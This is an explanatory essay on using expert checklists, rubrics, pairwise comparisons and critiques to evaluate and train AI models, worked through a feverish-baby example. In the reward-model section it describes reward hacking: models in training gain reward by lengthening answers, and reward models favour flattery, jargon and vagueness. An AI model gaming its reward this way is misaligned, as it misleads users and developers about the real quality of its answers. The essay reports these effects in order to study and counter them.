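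*OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) reports a study in which medical students, residents and experienced family physicians each interviewed two simulated psychiatric patients. The experienced physicians got the highest global ratings and the lowest checklist scores. A likely explanation is that students ask every question on the list, while experienced physicians go straight to the questions that matter for that patient and get no credit for knowing which ones to skip.

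Something similar may be happening in HealthBench. Replies that physicians wrote without AI scored 0.13 on criteria written by other physicians, according to Inspect Evals. The best models of April 2025 scored about 0.49, and physicians who could use those models' answers did no better than the models. The physicians writing without AI may have left out things they knew were important, as the surgeons did when they taught colonoscopy, or things that a good reply doesn't need. The scores don't show which, and writing to chatbot users is also an unfamiliar task for physicians.

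Later research was more favourable to checklists. Wood and Pugh pointed out in 2019 that the belief that checklists are insensitive to expertise rested mainly on those two psychiatry stations. They analysed 27 stations from examinations of internal medicine residents in their first four years. Both kinds of score rose equally with training at 13 stations, and the global ratings rose while the checklist scores didn't at only one. The two results are compatible, because all of Wood and Pugh's candidates were still in training, while Hodges and colleagues found the reversal among practising physicians, who have had longer to learn which steps they can leave out.

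Across 45 simulation studies that used both checklists and global ratings, the two scores had an average correlation of 0.76. Raters agreed about equally well with either format (0.81 for checklists, 0.78 for global ratings), but global ratings were more consistent from station to station (0.80, against 0.69 for checklists). Results varied widely between studies. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, which tested 144 residents, the correlation between checklist and global scores was only 0.19, and the checklist had poor reliability. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of 45 physicians performing heart ultrasounds, the checklist was more reliable than the global rating and could distinguish levels of expertise.

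The ultrasound checklist had five-point items instead of boxes to tick, which the study suggests may explain its success. If that is right, part of what checklists lose comes from forcing each item into yes or no, rather than from listing items. HealthBench and PRBench both use binary criteria. But an examiner using graded items has to judge how well the candidate did each thing, which requires more expertise than ticking a box and brings back some of the disagreement that binary items are meant to prevent. *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations* notes that doctors also often disagree about which items belong on a checklist and how much each should be worth.

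### Criteria that appear during marking

Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that no fixed list of individual qualities can fully determine the quality of a piece of work as a whole. University teachers told him of essays that were brilliant overall but not outstanding on each criterion, and of others that did well on every criterion but were mediocre overall. Sometimes the teachers could trace the mismatch to a decisive strength or weakness that wasn't on the list, but they couldn't count it because they had promised students to use only the list.

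Sadler attributes this to sampling. Rubrics for essays commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but he collected more than 50 from published lists and says even those were incomplete. A list is adequate only if nobody can find outstanding work that fails some criteria, or poor work that meets them all. The short rubric for the baby fails this test because B meets everything on it.

He also doubts that criteria stay separate in use. Teachers often find that the first few items they score already account for everything they noticed, which leaves little for the rest. Many form an overall impression instead of working from the list, and when the total doesn't match it, they adjust the marks for individual criteria until it does.

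Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011), in *Mark my words*, found much the same when they asked 12 lecturers to think aloud while grading. The lecturers judged each assignment as a whole. Many didn't use the written criteria, and those who did mostly used them afterwards to check or justify a grade. A model judge that scores each criterion in a separate call can't adjust its scores to fit an overall grade, because no call includes the total. Its scores therefore follow the rubric more closely, but this also removes the step where a teacher would have noticed that the rubric was wrong.

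Sadler's evidence comes from conversations with colleagues, and he doesn't say how often the problems occur. Panadero and Jonsson (2020), in *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, object that several critics rely on anecdotes or have only high-stakes grading in mind. The evidence that rubrics improve consistency is better. Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby reviewed 75 studies in 2007 and concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially when they are specific to the topic and come with examples or training for the raters. They did not find that a rubric alone makes judgments valid. More generally, Yang and colleagues point out that raters can agree because they are all responding to the same surface features.

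Reading some answers first may not be enough for experts to complete their lists. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine software practitioners try this with a tool that suggests criteria and asks the user to grade a model's outputs. The model extracted the names of people, companies and other things from tweets. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also needed to grade outputs to find out what their criteria were. The team calls the resulting changes in the criteria "criteria drift".

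Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they hadn't expected. The same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them had required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after reading more outputs they wanted to accept a list if most of its items were. Another participant couldn't decide whether to accept "Nike" when the tweet had said "#Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

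Drift of this kind isn't always an improvement. Accepting "most" instead of "all" could correct a rule that was too strict, or it could lower the standard to match what the model produces. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the same doubt about domain experts, who tended to add criteria about formatting and readability after seeing outputs. They may have been partly discovering what they valued and partly reacting to those particular texts. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would settle the criteria, because the changes depended on the outputs, and a new model produces new ones. Their participants were developers working on a small task, so the study provides little evidence of how much a physician's criteria would change.

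Some developers now build revision into the process. In *ARE-bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on real research work, the task's writer checks every item that an agent failed. If the failure was due to a problem with the rubric, the writer revises the rubric or the instructions and runs the task again. This works well for finding criteria that are unfair or badly worded, but less well for finding missing ones, since an answer can't fail an item that isn't there. To find those, an expert has to read answers that scored well and look for reasons to dislike them.

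### When a formula beats the expert it copies

Psychologists have good evidence that a rubric is often more accurate than an expert's overall impression, which has so far served as the standard here. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical rules, on questions such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. The rules did as well or better in nearly all of them.

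In 1970, Lewis Goldberg analyzed the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists who had read the personality test results of 861 patients, each consisting of 11 scores, and had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones. For each psychologist, he fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to predict that psychologist's judgments. He did not use the correct diagnoses to fit these formulas, but on average they were more accurate than the psychologists whose judgments they predicted.

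To see how a copy can beat the original, divide a judgment into three parts:

judgment = weighted sum of the cues + insight the sum can't express + noise

Sources of noise include tiredness, the order of the cases and the expert's mood that day. The formula keeps only the weighted sum, so it loses both the noise and the insight. If the noise reduces accuracy more than the insight improves it, the formula is more accurate than the expert.

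Robyn Dawes collected similar comparisons in 1979, and added one in which every cue simply had the same weight. The figures are correlations with what turned out to be true:

| Prediction | Human judges | Formula copying the judges | Equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Professors' later ratings of students they admitted | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 |

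Equal weights did better than the judges and better than the weights inferred from their judgments. Dawes concluded that experts are good at choosing what to look at and bad at combining it. This is encouraging for rubrics, because the expert chooses the criteria and a formula adds up the points. It also suggests that a developer need not worry too much about whether a criterion deserves 5 points or 7.

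The advantage depends on conditions that rubrics for AI training only partly meet. Goldberg's psychologists had the same 11 scores for every patient and no other information, so the formula couldn't miss a cue that the psychologist had seen. When a rubric grades an open-ended answer, the expert chooses the cues, and omitting one can cause more error than noise does. Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that the professor has just broken a leg should ignore the formula. Such exceptions are common in medicine and law, and an expert writing a rubric has to foresee them.

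Adding up cues also requires each cue to point the same way whatever else is true. A higher grade average is a good sign in almost any applicant, so adding it to the score works. Instructions for retaking a temperature are good in one reply and dangerous in another, but addition gives them the same credit in both, as C shows. Equal weights work well when good signs tend to occur together, because most sensible weightings then put the candidates in roughly the same order. But A and B have different strengths, so their order depends on the weights. B comes first when the opening sentences are worth 6 points, and A does when they are worth 8.

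Meehl, Goldberg and Dawes could check predictions against a diagnosis, a grade or a later rating, so they could show that what the formula discarded was mostly noise. Nobody has such a check for the tone of a reply to a parent or the judgment in a legal brief. When a physician and a rubric disagree about A and B, it may be because the physician was having a bad night or because the physician saw something the rubric left out. One way to tell is to ask several physicians who haven't seen the rubric. Noise should differ from one physician to the next, so if most of them prefer A, the rubric is probably missing something.

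## What a choice between two answers records

A physician can choose the better of two replies without being able to explain why it is better. Psychologists have measured quality from choices like this for about a century, on the view that people are more consistent when they compare two things than when they give one thing a mark. Yang and colleagues trace that observation to Louis Thurstone. His *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) suggests a reason for it, though it doesn't test it, and provides the mathematics for turning choices into a scale.

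Thurstone started from the fact that judges are inconsistent. Someone who sees the same two samples of handwriting on several occasions won't always pick the same one, because each sample looks better on some days than on others. A judge in a generous mood will see more merit than usual in any sample. This raises the marks the judge gives, but often doesn't change a choice between two samples, because both look better. Thurstone also described an opposing effect, in which an unusually fine sample makes the one beside it look worse, but he thought this was slight for things as complex as handwriting.

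The inconsistency is what makes a scale possible. If judges prefer one sample 99% of the time, the two are far apart in quality, and if they prefer it 55% of the time, the two are close. In the simplest version of Thurstone's law, the apparent quality of every sample fluctuates equally, and the distance between two samples is

S₁ − S₂ = √2 · x₁₂

Here x₁₂ is the point on a standard normal curve where the area to the left equals the share of judgments favouring sample 1. If 76% of judgments favour sample 1, x₁₂ is about 0.71 and the distance is 1. One unit is the standard deviation of a single sample's apparent quality across occasions.

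When a group makes the judgments, Thurstone's law assumes that the members vary around a shared view. Thurstone warned that this assumption fails if prejudices for or against particular features split the group. A panel of doctors or lawyers can also split this way.

### From choices to scores

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. It replaces Thurstone's normal curve with a formula that is easier to compute, and the two usually give similar results. The formula is simplest when written as odds:

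odds of choosing A over B = e^(r(A) − r(B))

Suppose 15 physicians compare three replies to the parent of the feverish baby, two at a time: A, B and a new reply, D. D gives the right advice but never explains why the baby's age matters.

| Pair | Votes | Odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A against B | 10 to 5 | 2 |
| B against D | 10 to 5 | 2 |
| A against D | 12 to 3 | 4 |

Only the differences between scores matter, so D's score can be set to 0. B then needs a score of about 0.69 to have odds of 2 to 1 against D, because e^0.69 is about 2. A needs twice that score, about 1.39, to have the same odds against B. These scores predict odds of 4 to 1 for A against D, which matches the physicians' vote of 12 to 3. Real votes rarely fit this well, so a program looks for the scores that make the full set of votes most probable. If most physicians preferred A to B, B to D and D to A, no set of scores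 could reproduce their choices.

The scores would have predicted the result for A against D even if nobody had compared the two. This makes the method practical for large collections. A hundred essays form 4,950 pairs, but judges need to see only some of those pairs.

### Evidence from schools

Education researchers call this method comparative judgment. Teachers pick the better of two pieces of work, pair after pair, and software calculates the scores from their choices. In one of the best-known studies, which Alastair Pollitt reported in 2012, 54 judges compared 1,000 pieces of writing by children aged 9 to 11. Each piece appeared in about 16 comparisons. The scores had a reliability of 0.96, which means that an estimated 96% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between the pieces.

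Pollitt's software used adaptive pairing, matching pieces that had similar scores so far. This should save effort, because a close contest is more informative than a mismatch. But Tom Bramley, a researcher at the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, showed in 2015 that adaptive pairing can inflate the reliability statistic. In his simulations, the statistic could be high even when the judges chose at random. An essay that wins its first few comparisons by luck is then paired with other early winners, and losing to one of them barely lowers its score. It may never be compared with the essays that lost early, so the chance gap between the two groups persists.

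One way to check a reliability figure is to split the judges into two groups, compute scores from each group's choices and see whether the scores agree. Each group needs its own pairings, because if the same adaptive process chose the pairs for both, chance effects of that process could make the scores agree.

In 2019, Verhavert and colleagues combined results from 49 comparative judgment assessments and found that each piece of work needs 10 to 14 comparisons for a reliability of 0.70, and 26 to 37 for 0.90. Since every comparison involves two pieces, 100 essays would take about 500 to 700 choices to reach 0.70 and 1,300 to 1,850 to reach 0.90. AI developers rarely collect that many choices about any one answer, and rely on the reward model to find patterns across many questions.

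Reliable scores could still measure the wrong thing, such as neat handwriting. Ian Jones and Matthew Inglis tested validity in 2015 with a mathematics exam on problem solving. Its writers did not have to produce a marking scheme, and their questions were less structured than usual. After 750 secondary school pupils took the exam, mathematics education experts assessed the work by comparison. Markers also graded it with a detailed scheme that the researchers created for the study. The comparisons did well on the study's measures of reliability and validity, which included agreement with the marks.

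Like the exam writers, AI developers who plan to score answers with rubrics may avoid tasks that are hard to write criteria for, even if experts could easily compare the answers. Yang and colleagues found that lawyers' comparisons recovered an intended order of quality better than their rubric scores did.

### What "A is better" leaves out

A physician who chooses between two replies can judge each one as a whole. Reply C, which told the parent to wait an hour first, earned nearly as many rubric points as reply A, but a physician asked to choose between them would pick A without counting points. Yang and colleagues cite education research in which comparisons captured creativity, persuasiveness and depth of analysis.

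The record of the physician's choice between A and B contains only the letter A. A is shorter than B, puts the instruction first and may sound calmer, and any of these differences could have decided the choice. A developer could find out more by moving the "tonight" instruction to the start of B, changing nothing else and asking again. If the physician now chose B, the order must have mattered. But each test requires another comparison and would miss a preference that depends on two features together, such as a dislike of long replies only when the instruction comes late.

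The choice also doesn't record how much better A is. Collecting more votes is of limited help, because a Bradley-Terry score reflects how consistently people choose, not how much the difference matters. If two replies were identical except for a spelling mistake in one, nearly every physician would choose the clean one, and the gap between their scores would be large. If 15 physicians split 8 to 7 over two treatments, one of which could kill the baby, the gap would be only 0.13.

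A choice also doesn't show whether either answer is acceptable. If both replies told the parent to wait until morning, a physician could still pick the better written one, and training would reward it. Developers can ask annotators about acceptability separately. When Meta collected comparisons for its Llama 2 models in 2023, annotators also recorded how strongly they preferred the chosen answer and, for safety-related prompts, whether each answer was safe. They judged both answers unsafe in 35% of the safety comparisons.

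Finally, the physician can choose only between the two replies shown. If neither says when to call an ambulance, the choice can't record that a good reply would. The physician could include that advice in a demonstration, or list it as a criterion in a rubric before any model had given it.

A developer can therefore work out more from rubric scores than from a choice. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that two rubric scores imply a preference, while a preference merges all the criteria into one verdict and doesn't show which of them an answer met. The short rubric for the baby had four criteria, so a judge marking two replies gives eight yes-or-no verdicts, with 256 possible combinations. B scores higher than A in 120 of them, and someone who knows only that B won can't tell which of the 120 occurred.

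Preferences implied by total scores can be more reliable than the verdicts behind them, because a mistake on one criterion often doesn't change which answer scores higher. Xie and colleagues checked by hand a sample of GPT-4o's verdicts on individual criteria. They agreed with 90.9% of the verdicts, weighted by importance, and with 96% of the preferences implied for 50 pairs of answers. Many pairs were easy to order, however, because the team had deliberately generated answers of very different quality.

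### What a reward model learns from choices

A reward model has to predict the physician's choice from the text of the replies. For each pair, training tries to lower the loss

L = −log P(A preferred to B)

where the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability. Suppose the reward model currently scores A at 1.0 and B at 1.5. It then gives A only a 38% chance of being chosen, and the loss is 0.97. Training raises A's score and lowers B's, with a force proportional to the remaining 62%. If the model had already given A a 95% chance, the force would be proportional to 5%.

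The adjustment can reward anything that distinguishes A from B. The reward model may learn to give higher scores for early instructions, short replies, or a phrase that happens to occur in A. Other pairs should correct these accidental preferences, but they can't correct a preference for a feature that usually accompanies quality. For example, longer answers often contain more useful facts, so experts may choose them more often. A reward model can then predict many choices from length alone. Once reinforcement learning starts, the model in training can get a higher reward by adding words, which is easier than adding facts.

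In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj and colleagues measured such shortcuts for five features: length, heavy structure such as lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they made pairs of answers in which one version exaggerated it. Reward models and model judges favoured the exaggerated version in more than 60% of cases, and they disagreed with people's choices about 40% of the time. On average, the features had a slight negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) but a positive one with those of a strong reward model (+0.36). Further training on pairs designed to break the link between the features and the model's choices reduced the disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%.

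In the baby's case, a reward model that had learnt to give longer answers higher scores might score B above A even if every physician had chosen A. Most of its training pairs would concern other questions, and a few choices about feverish babies might not outweigh them.

Direct preference optimisation uses no reward model, but it learns from the same choices and is open to the same confusion. Its implied reward depends on how much more probable an answer has become. Suppose the penalty strength β is 0.1, and A has become four times as probable while B has become half as probable. A's implied reward is then higher than B's by 0.1 × log 8, or 0.21. This gives A only a 55% chance of being chosen, so training continues to widen the gap.

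Since only the gap between the two answers matters, the probability of both can fall as long as B's falls faster. The lost probability can go to an answer that was never compared. Noam Razin and colleagues showed in 2024 that training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" could make "Yes" much more likely, although "Yes" had not appeared in any comparison.

### GDPval: comparing models with professionals

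OpenAI uses expert comparisons to test models as well as to train them. For *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues collected 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, who averaged 14 years of experience. Each professional based a task on their own work and supplied the finished product, such as a legal brief, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. A task took about seven hours on average.

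For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation ranked the human's work and the models' without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The professionals agreed with each other 71% of the time, and an automated judge that OpenAI trained for the purpose agreed with them 66% of the time.

The main result is the share of comparisons in which the model's work wins or ties. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that the public leaderboard also reports wins alone. The best model in the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the time. Scores have risen a great deal since then, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, published in 2026:

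| Model | Wins or ties against professionals |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

OpenAI did not publish a GDPval score when it announced its later model GPT-6 Astra, as EconoTimes reported in *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026).

OpenAI's economists have since compared GDPval scores with how businesses use the company's models. Departments for which GPT-5.6 had improved more on the test tended to increase their use of OpenAI's most advanced models faster, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). The correlation across 19 departments was 0.34, small enough to have arisen by chance.

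Presentation probably influenced some of the professionals' choices. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on plain text tasks but 46% on PDFs. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that the two formats tend to come from different occupations and kinds of task. In a more direct test, they told GPT-5 to check its work, with instructions mostly about layout and formatting, and its win rate rose by five percentage points. Clear slides are part of good work for a client, so the gain may reflect better work, but the choices don't show how much accuracy a professional would give up for clearer slides.

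The professionals may sometimes have guessed which work came from a model, because work from GPT-5 and other OpenAI models often contained long dashes, Claude's tended to be in the first person, and Grok's occasionally included the name "Grok".

Some later studies replace the professionals with models. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a model judge combines the two formats by using the task's rubric when comparing an AI system's work with the expert's. Three such judges agreed with each other on 72% to 77% of comparisons, slightly more than the professionals did, but models can agree because they share the same biases.

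The comparisons didn't record how serious GPT-5's losses were, so Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals to rate a sample of the losing work. In about half of the new ratings, they judged the model's work acceptable but weaker than the human's. In another 29%, they judged it bad or catastrophic, with about 3% in the catastrophic group, which included errors such as a wrong diagnosis. In the remaining 23%, they judged the model's work better than the human's. GPT-5.5's higher score likewise doesn't show how serious its remaining losses are. A win doesn't prove that the work was usable either, since the human's version may also have been poor.

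GDPval leaves out tasks that require extensive tacit knowledge, and its instructions give the context that a professional would normally have to discover. When the instructions were shortened to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble working out the missing context.

The professionals also wrote detailed justifications for their choices, and the team sorted these justifications by topic. The most common reason Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they had not fully followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of its formatting.

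## Critiques, rationales and criteria drawn from comparisons

OpenAI could tell why models lost on GDPval only because the professionals had explained their choices. Experts can explain their judgments in a critique, which describes what is right or wrong in a particular answer, or in a rationale, which gives the reason for a verdict, such as a choice between two answers. They can also edit an answer directly, with or without giving a reason.

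### What two sentences add to a choice

Suppose the physician chooses reply A for the parent of the feverish baby and adds a short critique:

> A opens by telling the parent to go tonight. B's advice on retaking the temperature is correct, but a frightened parent may stop to follow it before reaching the instruction to go.

The critique gives the position of the instruction as the reason for preferring A, rather than A's length or tone. It also notes that B's advice is correct, whereas a reward model trained only on the choice might have learnt to treat that advice as a fault. A model could also use the critique to repair B by moving its last paragraph to the top.

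The physician still hasn't told the developer whether the repaired B would be as good as A, or whether the order would matter as much for a healthy four-year-old. If the physician edits B only by moving the instruction, the developer gets a finished reply and a new comparison between the original and edited versions of B.

### Training on the revised answer

One way to use a critique is to have the model revise its answer, then train it to give the revised answer on the first try. Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues tried this in 2022 with GPT-3's summaries. They gave the model its own summary with a person's written criticism and had it write several revisions. They then picked the revision most similar to the criticism and fine-tuned GPT-3 to produce it from the original text alone. With only 100 critiques, the model's summaries became roughly as good as people's.

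Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, built the same idea into reinforcement learning. The model answers a question, receives a critique and revises. Training then changes the probability of the revised answer given only the original question, in proportion to

reward of the revision − average reward of the first attempts

If two of eight first attempts were right, a correct revision scores +0.75 and a wrong one scores −0.25. Once every first attempt is right, a correct revision scores 0, because the model no longer needs the critique. A second method also trains the model to predict the critique.

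| Task | Reward only | Learning from revisions | Learning to predict critiques |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic puzzles about liars and truth-tellers | 37% | 80% | 88% |
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 53% | 55% | 57% |
| Short stories, scored out of 10 by a model | 6.8 | 8.8 | 8.4 |

Learning from revisions worked less well when the team replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the model's answer was correct. But the critiques came from a model with 235 billion parameters, and the model in training had 8 billion. The larger model could pass on its own ability to solve the puzzles, as an expert might, but it could also write far more critiques than any expert. The gains in mathematics were small.

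*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected critiques and edits from people. Nvidia paid more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries, recruited by Scale AI and one other firm. Those who worked on science and programming needed qualifications such as a related degree or software engineering experience. Three to five annotators each wrote a critique of 2 to 10 sentences on an answer, and the team kept the three critiques whose overall verdicts agreed most. Other annotators then edited the answer to follow the critiques. The training data contains critiques of 81,642 answers and edits of 14,461.

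At first, many editors ignored the critiques and made whatever changes they thought were needed. On average, their versions were 122 characters shorter than the originals, while edits that followed the critiques were 33 characters longer. The team suspects that editors found it easier to delete text than to write it. Developers who want to learn what an expert thinks of an answer therefore need to check that the edit reflects the expert's critique, especially if someone else made the edit.

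Nvidia used this data to train one model to write critiques and another to edit answers. After supervised fine-tuning, the editing model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, probably because human editors keep most of an answer, so copying all of it gets most tokens right. Nvidia stopped the copying with reinforcement learning, using a reward model trained to prefer good edits to both bad edits and unchanged answers.

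Together, the two models raised Llama 3.3 70B's score from 62.4 to 74.8 on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests where a model grades the responses. A stronger model's score rose only from 85.0 to 87.0, and the margins of error overlapped. The team also trained an editor that never saw critiques. It scored 84.5 on Arena Hard, while a similar editor that saw critiques scored 86.4. On the easier questions of another test, the editor without critiques did better, scoring 67.4 to the other's 64.4. Critiques seem to help most when mistakes are hard to see.

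The team then generated many drafts, critiques and edits for each question, chose the best result with a reward model, and fine-tuned on it. The stronger model's score rose to 88.4 without using critiques when answering. The extra drafts and the selection also contributed to this gain, so it can't be attributed to the critiques alone.

### Training a critic

Developers can also use critiques as demonstrations to train a model to write more of them. William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2022 with people's critiques of summaries. Readers who saw the model's critiques found about 50% more flaws than readers who worked alone. In 2024, OpenAI trained CriticGPT to find mistakes in computer code. Contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described them as if they had just found them, so the developers knew of at least one real fault in each program. On code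 with naturally occurring mistakes, reviewers preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of human contractors 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it made this mistake less often than the model did alone.

Learning to criticise may also make a model better at solving problems. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) trained models to critique answers by maximising log P(c | x, y), where x is the question, y the answer and c the critique. GPT-4o wrote the 50,000 critiques and judged about 56% of the answers correct. The team then tested the models on solving mathematics problems and compared them with models trained to imitate answers that GPT-4o had checked or written.

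| Starting model | Best result from imitating answers | Result from learning to critique |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 24.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.2% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.4% | 57.1% |

The figures are averages over six tests. Shorter critiques still gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B a score of 55.2%, so longer training texts don't explain the difference. A critique of a wrong solution shows where the reasoning fails, which a correct solution leaves out. The quality of the critic matters too, since critiques from the weaker GPT-4o-mini lowered the score to 52.0%. This is a reason to expect more from expert critiques in fields where experts still notice more than models do, but the experiment didn't use any expert critiques.

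### Rewarding a choice made for the right reasons

Some reward models write a critique of two answers before choosing one. Developers usually reward them only for choosing the same answer a person chose. Since there are only two options, a model can often choose correctly for a bad reason, and training then reinforces that reason.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often models make the same choice as an annotator for different reasons. When Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with an annotator's choice, its critique failed to match the main points of the annotator's critique 26% of the time, compared with 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one example, a model and an annotator chose the same account of the causes of the French Revolution. The model judged both accounts factually correct and chose the one that was better organised, while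 the annotator had rejected the other for its historical errors. To address this, the team gives no reward for a wrong choice, the usual reward for a right one, and a bonus if the critique also matches the person's.

Few comparisons come with a critique, however. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, had critiques from *HelpSteer3* for 12,000 pairs of answers and bare choices for another 48,000. A language model turned each critique into a list of key points, and a second model learnt to write such lists for pairs without critiques. Another model checks the reward model's critique against the list and computes

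score = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m is the number of points the critique gets right, u the number it omits and e the number it misstates. The physician's critique contains three points: A puts the instruction first, B delays it, and B's temperature advice is correct. A model's critique that covers the first two and omits the third scores 4/5, or 0.8. If it calls the temperature advice wrong, it scores 4/6, or 0.67.

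With a 12-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family, this method averaged 70.3% on seven tests of reward models, compared with 67.4% for training on the choices alone and 65.2% for imitating the human critiques. Using key points only for the 12,000 pairs with critiques lowered the results on all seven tests. A small set of critiques can therefore improve what a model learns from many choices that have none.

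Both methods treat the annotator's critique as the correct explanation. When a model's reasons differ from the annotator's, the model may be wrong, but it may also have identified a different flaw, or the annotator may have misreported why they made their choice.

### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

People can be wrong about the causes of their own choices. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed the evidence for this in 1977. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings in a row. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have affected them. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain a choice by thinking of a plausible cause, as an observer would, rather than by looking inward.

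In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials they secretly swapped the photographs before asking for a reason. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made, and some cited features found only in the face they had rejected.

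Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied to Nisbett and Wilson in 1980 that the accuracy of people's reports depends on what they are asked and when. Someone who thinks aloud while working can report whatever currently has their attention. Someone who has to explain afterwards why they did something may have to guess, because they never attended to the cause or have forgotten it. On this view, the shoppers' mistakes don't discredit what a physician says while reading A and B. In 2011, Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best reviewed 94 studies and found support for part of the argument. Thinking aloud made almost no difference to how well people did a task, but asking them to explain themselves changed their performance, usually for the better.

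Giving reasons can also make a judgment worse. In a 1991 experiment, Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters had already ranked. The ratings of students who only tasted the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for students who listed their reasons for liking or disliking each jam before rating it. Wilson and Schooler suggested that these students had focused on qualities that were easy to put into words and then adjusted their ratings to match.

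Experts may be less vulnerable to this, since Wilson and colleagues found in 1989 that explaining an attitude changed it mainly among people who knew little about the subject. But experts can still misdescribe how they make judgments. In 1986, John Kirwan and colleagues compared rheumatologists' accounts of how they weighed the signs of rheumatoid arthritis with the weights implied by their assessments of patients, and reported that the accounts were inaccurate.

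For training, a physician's stated reason for a choice can be more useful than the real cause. If the physician preferred A because it was short, but wrote that its instruction came first, the written reason would be better to train on because it is medically sound. But if the physician noticed something important about B, couldn't put it into words and wrote down a lesser complaint, a model rewarded for repeating that complaint would learn the wrong lesson. Asking for the choice before the reason at least keeps the need to explain from influencing the choice, and accepting "I can't say why" as an answer would reduce the pressure to invent a reason.

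### Deriving criteria from choices

Another approach is to collect bare choices and have a model work out criteria that explain them. This could give a developer a reusable rubric without asking the expert to write one. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) does this for pictures made or edited by AI, but the procedure would work in the same way for text:

1. A model receives a request, the two answers and the recorded choice. It writes five candidate rubrics that could explain why the chosen answer won.
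2. A judge tries out each candidate rubric on the same pair, to check that it supports the recorded choice.
3. If a rubric fails, the model revises it and the judge checks it again. After a fixed number of failures, the program discards it.
4. Once the program has gone through all the pairs, a model groups the surviving criteria by theme and merges them into a single rubric.
5. A judge uses the merged rubric to choose between new answers. In reinforcement learning, the winner gets a fixed positive reward and the loser a fixed negative one.

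Given the physician's choice of A over B, the criterion "says 'tonight' in the opening sentences" would pass the second step, while "names more warning signs" would fail because it favours B. But "uses fewer words" would also pass, although the physician might not care about length. The check removes criteria that contradict the choice but doesn't show which of the remaining ones the physician used.

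On a large dataset of people's choices between pictures, the merged rubric raised GPT-5's agreement with those choices from 72.4% to 76.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 76.6% to 78.3%. The criteria therefore helped predict people's preferences, but they came from a model that already agreed with people most of the time, and they may partly reflect that model's own preferences.

*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses people's choices to improve a general guideline for writing rubrics. A model proposes additions, deletions and changes to the guideline. A judge applies each new version to about 2,000 pairs that people have labelled, and the system keeps the versions with which the judge matches the labels most often. The model that proposes the changes receives only the agreement rate, not the pairs, so it can't tailor the guideline to particular examples. For specialised fields,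 experts or developers examine the judge's mistakes and edit the guideline.

When two new answers arrive, the judge lists their differences, writes weighted criteria for that pair and rates the first answer against the second on each criterion, from −2 (much worse) to +2 (much better). The result is the weighted average of these ratings. Suppose the judge gives 6 points to the position of the instruction, 4 to the warning signs and 3 to the advice on retaking the temperature. If A is much better on position and slightly worse on the other two, its result is

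(6 × 2 − 4 × 1 − 3 × 1) / 13 = 0.38

and A wins. With the same weights and yes-or-no criteria, B won by one point. Ratings of degree can therefore capture a preference that a checklist misses, but if the judge considers A only slightly better on position, the result falls to −0.08 and B wins again.

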